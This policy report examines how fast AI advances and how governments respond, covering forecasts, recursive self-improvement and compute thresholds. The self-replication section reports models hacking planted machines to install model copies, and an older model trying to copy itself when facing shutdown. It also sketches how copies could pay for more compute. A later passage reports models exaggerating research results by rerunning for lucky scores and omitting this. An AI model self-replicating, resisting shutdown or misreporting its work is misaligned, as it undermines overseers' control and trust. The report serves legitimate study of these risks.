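The model's reasoning holds up better than its numbers. Ge and his coauthors prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. Growth stops after the last one. If this describes AI, continued exponential growth depends on further breakthroughs, which nobody can guarantee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support, finding that progress on several measures of ability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the current pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once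 reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, which produced the reasoning models) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A return to slower exponential growth would be very different from a plateau, but the two would look alike at first.

METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data produce very different ceilings. For example, METR's own S-curve, fitted to data up to early 2025, put the turning point far in the future. Ge and his coauthors added several months of data, used a different method and found a turning point in the past. But the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about the next few years, because the trend depends on continued spending, research and growth in training compute.

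### Who guessed too low and who too high

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organized a contest to forecast AI scores on four tests. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. They also guessed too low on an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. On a test of recognizing images altered to fool the model, they predicted 70.4%, which was higher than the actual 66.6%.

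Exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for the mathematics error. A test score cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%, and this test was only months old, so forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. They expected rapid progress, with the score nearly doubling in a year, but underestimated how much a large model would improve after training on far more mathematical text.

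In a larger tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters said 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that dramatic change is rare, which probably made their estimate too low in this case.

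Other forecasters have overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought time horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. A year later he underestimated progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 15 to 30% in 2026, while METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Greenblatt routinely works with doubling times, and a fixed bias would not make him wrong in both directions.

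*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how a careful forecaster can still guess too low. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. Then Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours in late 2025, so a doubling time of 131 days would have given roughly 40 hours by the end of 2026, at the top of the forecaster's range. The forecaster compounded correctly but probably used too long a doubling time, the same kind of mistake SAGE made in March 2020.

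O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply Bartlett's complaint to AI and warn that policymakers may be underestimating how fast it will change. They note that between 2020 and April 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved from 2062 to 2032. This large revision doesn't show that the earlier forecasters misjudged an exponential, because their answers also depended on what they thought such a system would require, and nobody yet knows whether 2032 is right. Few policymakers publish numerical forecasts, so nobody can score their predictions in this way.

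Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do on tests, as AISI did with Zero Energy, and to overestimate what people can accomplish with those models, as in the trial with 153 novices.

### The gap between tests and real work

METR's tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The tasks have clear instructions, a computer can check the answers, and nobody has to negotiate with colleagues. The people METR timed also lacked the background knowledge of someone doing the job. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might take an experienced employee an hour or two.

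Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses this data to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart to current models gives task lengths 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

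If that gap stayed the same, it would delay the effects of AI without preventing them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 22 months if the doubling time is 131 days, or almost three years if it is seven months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, contains contrary evidence. In March, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At these success rates, the length of task they could complete had more than doubled in seven months, at least matching METR's original trend. Both findings could be correct if agents are improving faster at long tasks than they are becoming reliable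 at short ones. Results varied by type of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

Work that requires judgment is even harder to measure. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

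Cost can also limit the effect of a capable model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared people and AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt. Agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model, and beyond that people achieved more improvement for the same money. The two best models shortened the training time by only about 1% and 1.5%, though they started from a version that contributors had already improved dozens of times.

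### Slow adoption

Even a model that does real work well has little effect until people use it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step usually takes longest. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it, not just replace the steam engine. Safety rules slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

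If they are right, it is a mistake to expect unemployment to double when the time horizon doubles, and a policymaker who expects gradual change in most workplaces is not showing exponential growth bias. Kapoor has continued to stress the limits of tests. He told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

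In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that AI spreads faster than electricity did because individuals can adopt it without waiting for their institutions. Doctors and lawyers were already consulting chatbots on their own. AI companies are an extreme case. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This figure measures spending rather than results, and OpenAI's researchers have better access to AI than almost anyone. But a company that builds AI doesn't need slower institutions' permission to use it, so delays in adoption do little to slow AI that helps build its successors.

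Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an AI system, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's network needs only one model that works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misuse is a risk and recommend strengthening the defenses of potential targets, but slow adoption can delay those defenses too.

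## AI systems that copy or improve themselves

Matheny's second premise is that AI, like pathogens and computer worms, can copy itself and perhaps modify itself. The number of running copies of an AI system depends mostly on how many chips someone will pay for, while improvement depends on research, some of which AI systems now do themselves.

### Why running copies follow investment

An AI model is a set of files that mostly hold its weights, the numbers set during training. Copying the files is easy, but a copy does nothing until it runs on suitable chips. A company with enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model gains nothing by storing a million. To run twice as many, it has to double its chips or find a way to run each copy with half the computing power. Either one takes money and research, so the number of running copies grows more like an improvement trend than an epidemic.

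*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) assumes that a high-end Nvidia chip costs $2.50 an hour, so even a small model that fits on one chip costs about $60 a day to run. Heavy use of the best models costs far more. According to OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use there used $23,000 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, slightly more than double the September figure. After another year at that rate, the same researcher would be using $127 million of AI a day. This growth looks like an epidemic, but it lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps supplying the computing power.

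An AI system could get around this limit by stealing computing power or by earning enough to rent it. If each copy cost $60 a day to run and earned $120, its profit could pay for another copy the next day. The number of copies would then double daily until they ran out of customers or chips to rent.

### Self-replication tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests, in 2025. That December, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that models' success rate on AISI's self-replication evaluations had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures do not give a useful doubling time because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

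The tests are also simplified. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. A replication attempt can fail at any necessary step. If it took five independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, only about 8% of attempts would succeed.

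In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into other computers on a controlled network and install working copies of a model there. The researchers had planted security weaknesses for the models to find. According to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both installed Qwen, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, rather than themselves, because their developers do not release their files. When Qwen models had to copy themselves, a small version succeeded 33% of the time and a larger, older one 19%. An outbreak that Claude started would therefore continue at Qwen's success rate.

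In one run, the small Qwen model spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped it after three stages of about 54 minutes each. Each copy made only one more, so the growth was linear. If every copy had kept making new ones at the same pace, the number of copies would have doubled about every 54 minutes, somewhat more slowly than Code Red.

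Like an epidemic, such an outbreak would grow only if each copy produced more than one other, on average, before someone shut it down. At a success rate of 33%, that would take more than three attempts per copy. Every target would also need a powerful chip. If copies searched at random and only one vulnerable machine in a thousand had such a chip, the worm equation would give a maximum number of infected machines a thousand times lower and a doubling time a thousand times longer.

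Experts disagree about how much the Palisade result matters. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said we are quickly nearing the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert outside the study, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought real networks with even moderate monitoring would be much harder targets. He pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous. It would also be slow, taking at least 13 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

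O'Reilly's objection is strong for today's largest models, but it may weaken over time. The smaller Qwen model copied itself more reliably than its larger predecessor, so a copy does not have to be enormous to carry on the attack. If developers keep making smaller models more capable, capable models will be easier to move and more computers will be able to run them.

These tests measure whether models can replicate when told to. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Futurism mentions a simulated test in which an older OpenAI model tried to copy itself to another drive after learning it faced shutdown, though the researchers had set up the situation to see what it would do.

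### When each doubling is faster than the last

AI systems modify themselves mainly by doing some of the research behind their successors, not by mutating when someone copies them. A better virus has to outcompete older strains, but a company can quickly replace every copy of its old model with the new one. If the new model is also better at research, the next improvement may come sooner.

Suppose some measure of AI ability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

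12 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Size relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 21.6 months | 4 |
| 3rd | 7.7 months | 29.3 months | 8 |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 40.3 months | 32 |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 53.6 months | 1,024 |
| 20th | 5 days | 59.3 months | about 1 million |
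| 30th | 14 hours | 59.9 months | about 1 billion |

An official who saw the quantity double in the first year, and assumed it would keep doubling every year, would expect 32-fold growth in five years. The quantity passes that level after 40 months because it grows faster than exponentially. Better intuition about exponential growth would not correct the official's estimate.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI research would speed up in this way. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. By one simple measure, training a model to match the language model GPT-2 took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

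The outcome depends on an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when efficiency rises by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, stays constant, each doubling takes

2^(1 − ε)

times as long as the one before. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last, and above 1, every doubling takes less time. The example above corresponds to an elasticity of 1.32.

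| Elasticity | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1.1 | 25.2 months | 191 months |
| 1 | 1 | 24.0 months | 120 months |
| 1.15 | 0.9 | 22.8 months | 78 months |
| 1.32 | 0.8 | 21.6 months | 54 months |

In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, the total elasticity is the sum of two effects. The first is how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone is well below 1, because the easy ideas are found first and companies need ever more researchers to keep up the pace. The second is that more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement. Growth accelerates without extra people or chips only if the two effects add up to more than 1.

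Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could take over all AI research and progress could still slow down, if new ideas became harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

They also roughly estimated where the industry stands, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI ability. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. By this estimate, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

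### What would break the pattern

The 0.8 in the example would have to stay constant while everything else about AI research changed. Several shortages could push it up towards 1 or beyond:

- Human judgment, if AI systems can do only some of the work.
- Computing power, which companies have to divide between experiments, training new models and running the AI researchers.
- Data, if new models need more high-quality material than companies can collect.

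In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that when AI speeds up only part of a process, the slowest part limits the overall speed. If AI did 80% of the work of research a hundred times faster and the other 20% took as long as before, research overall would go less than five times faster. Speeding up that 80% a thousand times instead would barely change the result.

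Experiments also take time, however clever the researcher is. The pattern in the example would have to fail long before the thirtieth doubling, when a lab would have 14 hours to think of an improvement, test it and train a better model.

But ability could still grow enormously before a limit takes effect. If the acceleration stopped after ten doublings, ability would have grown 1,024-fold in 54 months, compared with 22-fold at a steady doubling time of 12 months. Greater output could also loosen some of the limits, since a company that earns more from its AI can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in their analysis, along with the possibility that politics or regulation slows progress.

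### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, measured how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, one of the abilities on which the feedback depends. They made eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing the best training data from a large pool of text. The model under test chooses which experiments to run, and a separate AI, the same one for every model, writes the code, so the tasks measure judgment separately from programming skill.

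The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. People and models had the same limit of 40 hours of computing on a single chip. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, but the interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of between 5-fold and 133-fold.

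This is a sharp acceleration, but so far the doubling time has shortened only once, and a constant rate fits the later models well. For growth to be faster than exponential, as in the example, the doubling time would have to keep shortening. The acceleration also does not show that research by AI systems caused it, because people and bigger budgets were improving the models at the same time.

Jaffe and Sherburn find a slower trend when they compare only the final scores and ignore how quickly a model reached them. Measured this way, models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because a model can reach the expert's result in half the time and then improve on it only slightly. Reaching each result sooner is very valuable if AI research consists mainly of many moderate gains, but the slower trend is the better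 guide if research depends on results that nobody can yet reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no method with a component new to the literature in 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. But the human experts' submissions contained nothing new of this kind either, so 40 hours of computing may be too little to produce it.

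Real research also rarely has a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not tried the harder version. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts checked how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

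When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that better research judgment alone would make successive doublings faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that abilities they did not measure improve equally fast.

They also added it to Cunningham and colleagues' model. When AI ran the whole lab, progress became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, this happened only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

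### Research without a score to aim for

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to find a new training method on their own. Epoch judged the results against a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

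OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method, so part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea as well as coming up with it.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. A lab that used such work would need people to check all of it by hand, which would slow a feedback loop.

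The comparison was demanding because the human method had already succeeded. Owen and Bye do not report how often other researchers would match it with the same resources, and one method is a small sample. Still, a system that could replace a research lab would have to find methods like this one regularly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for its own use of AI, and further credits for chips. For each question, it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results.

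The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many flaws the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

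The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive, and they acknowledge this as a possible bias. These are good reasons not to generalize from two papers, but they can hardly explain scores this low.

Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best human experts. But it failed badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as good evidence and when to start again. Current models are therefore much better at improving a score than at judging whether a line of research is worthwhile.

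Judgment about which research ideas are worth pursuing is hard to score because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time.

AI can still speed up research considerably without this judgment. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. If output were proportional to computing power, the agents would be worth about as much as 43% more computing power. However, a single speedup does not make every later doubling faster.

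### Measuring the change in the doubling time

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI likewise argues that labs should have to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such figures would be more informative about self-modification than another record test score.

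Even good figures might not give much warning. In the example with a limit of 60 months, the first two doublings take 21.6 months, compared with 24 at a constant rate. An analyst would have to detect that 10% difference, but the 95% interval for the latest doubling time on TasteVal is much wider, from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

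## Fixed legal thresholds and the speed of legislation

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. But training compute is growing exponentially, so a threshold that covers one or two exceptional models when legislators agree on it may cover dozens of ordinary ones a few years later.

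### How long a threshold lasts

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Developers of general-purpose models above it must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, unless they persuade the European Commission to exempt a particular model. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later adopted the same threshold.

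Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts 17 months. Epoch's earlier estimate, which covered leading models of all kinds since 2010, was fourfold to fivefold growth a year. At fourfold growth, the margin lasts 20 months.

Individual training runs follow this trend unevenly. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That was above the EU threshold months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, but only a fifth of the American threshold. At fivefold annual growth, a new model would have reached 10^26 by March 2024. The first released model to reach it was probably xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Grok 3 took about four times the threshold,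 which put it back on the trend.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took much longer to become enforceable than compute growth takes to use up a tenfold margin. Legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, but the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026. Over those 32 months, compute that grows four- to fivefold a year increases 40- to 70-fold.

### Too low and too high at once

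As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. More efficient training has the opposite effect, because developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Training efficiency doubles about every nine months by the simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues used. The table combines that rate with fivefold growth in the largest training runs.

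| Years since legislators chose the threshold | Largest training run, relative to the threshold | Compute needed to match a model that was at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.06 |

After three years, the largest training run is 125 times above the threshold, but a developer can match the original model with about a sixteenth of the compute the law specifies. The efficiency figure comes from matching GPT-2, a small, old model, so the rate for the most advanced models may differ. Developers can also improve models without much extra training, for example by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5.

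Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors, because raising it exempts more of the capable models and lowering it covers more of the ordinary ones. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to prevent a specific harm, such as AI guiding a beginner through making a virus, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If they worry mainly about models so new that defenders have had no time to prepare, it should rise with the size of the largest training runs.

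The number of covered models also determines how much work regulators have. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26. For a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast stayed between 14 and 16 new models a year.

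The laws differ in who can update the number:

- The European Commission can change the EU threshold by itself, although the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend this to six. It can also add individual models below the threshold.
- Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine which models companies had to report.
- In California, the legislature has to amend the law. A state department must recommend changes every year from 2027, but cannot make them.

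An amendment can reopen old disagreements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, notes that seemingly minor disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

### Amodei's essay on slow legislatures

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared legislatures to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and he expected AI to change beyond recognition in that time. He thought even governments' recent measures were at least a year behind.

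If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, a government a year behind has missed a sevenfold increase, and a law that takes three years would arrive after a 330-fold increase. Amodei's argument closely resembles Matheny's, but it is not independent support, because Amodei thanked Matheny for comments on drafts.

Amodei overstated one piece of evidence when he wrote that AI's scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general ability as computing power rises. Published scaling laws show only that a model's errors in predicting text fall by a roughly constant percentage each time training compute grows tenfold. Steady progress from scaling therefore requires exponential growth in compute and sustained funding for it.

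Amodei gives two reasons why policy fell behind. In 2023 and 2024, people who looked only at what AI could already do saw something like a new consumer app and favored leaving it alone, which is close to the error Matheny described. Amodei also acknowledged that nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so even willing legislators would have struggled to write a good law.

### The Collingridge dilemma

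David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and the public depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Exponential growth shortens the time between when a government notices a harm and when the country can no longer cope with it. A government that notices the harm at a hundredth of that level has 20 days to act if the harm doubles every three days, but 29 months if it doubles every 131 days. Twenty-nine months is enough for a quick legislature, but not for one that takes as long as the EU did.

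There are good reasons to accept some delay. Amodei thinks governments should usually be slow to use their powers because those powers are so great. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated tradeoffs. Drawing on his own company's experience, he wrote that if Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly mattered would very likely take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks would not be on the list. A company can revise its policy when it discovers such problems, but changing a law is much harder.

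Amodei says this is why Anthropic first supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Such laws let governments learn about a technology without committing to detailed rules. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for stricter rules. He proposed that qualified outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could block models that pose unacceptable risks.

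### An order that took days

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic called for this blocking power, the US Commerce Department used a different power against the company. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* confirm the shutdown.

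Anthropic had released Fable 5 earlier that week. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would have grown by less than 3% between the release and the order. Governments can therefore sometimes act quickly. The Commerce Department could do so partly because it relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies important to national security. Nobody had used the law on an AI model in this way before.

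The speed had drawbacks. An order about foreign nationals also cut off American users. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around one safeguard, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account because the order was not public.

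Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes how individual orders can together become a general policy that nobody has debated. When agencies make rules publicly, affected people can comment before the rules apply, but individual orders set precedents without this step. Hoefer also notes conflicting accounts of what prompted the order, ranging from a reported method of bypassing the safeguards to a single-source claim that a China-linked group had gained access.

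On any of these accounts, officials were reacting to a particular security concern. They could act quickly without understanding exponential growth, and their speed is weak evidence of whether they would act on a forecast.

### The November proposals

Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and proposed specific legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development.

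The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. If the doubling time is 131 days, 60 to 90 days is about half to two thirds of that time.

The wait would matter more if doublings kept getting faster, as in the earlier example with a limit of 60 months. If every doubling in that example required a new model, a 90-day wait for each model would start to slow progress at the eighth doubling, and a 60-day wait at the tenth. After that, growth could be no faster than exponential. Companies might respond by making larger improvements in each model, so the rule would not guarantee a steady pace.

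For the controls on overall pace, Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do over limits on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he suggested no values and would let an agency choose them. Capability thresholds avoid the problem that efficient training poses for compute limits, but the agency would need tests that stay difficult enough. METR was already running out of suitable tasks in 2026, and AISI's Zero Energy range did not stay difficult enough through the year.

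A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company could pass a limit only after proving that its safeguards were adequate. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that OpenAI's leaders did not explain the government's role or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. An agreement among companies could take effect sooner than a law, but it would bind only those that joined.

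Some politicians have also appealed to companies directly. A September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. It cited the speed of developments and stressed that the agreement would not replace government action.

### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. He made the same accusation against Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025, according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, disagreed and thought Clark and Amodei were sincere.

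*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large lab can absorb but which would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. His argument doesn't depend on whether the AI builders are sincere. Amodei answers that the law should cover only the companies building the most advanced models.

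That answer depends on how the law defines those companies. A fixed compute threshold would gradually strengthen Sacks's objection, because smaller labs will become able to afford training runs that only the largest can afford today. California reduces this problem by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue test can miss a small company with a dangerous model, and safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter.

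In September Sacks had raised a different objection, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without asking anyone because they lead the field. A voluntary slowdown would certainly take effect sooner than a law. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

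Critics who want more regulation also distrust Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race for market share is dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning it decide the pace. A leaked October draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting would have overridden state laws. Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to go further than Congress. Anthropic's June summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal. The leaked draft gives legislators reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it promotes as well as by its essays.

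Amodei's self-interest does not make him wrong about the speed of AI progress, which others have measured. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions METR's independence because a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic. But AISI, a British government body, found a similar doubling time for AI's hacking ability. The critics' argument about who would benefit from particular rules is much stronger.

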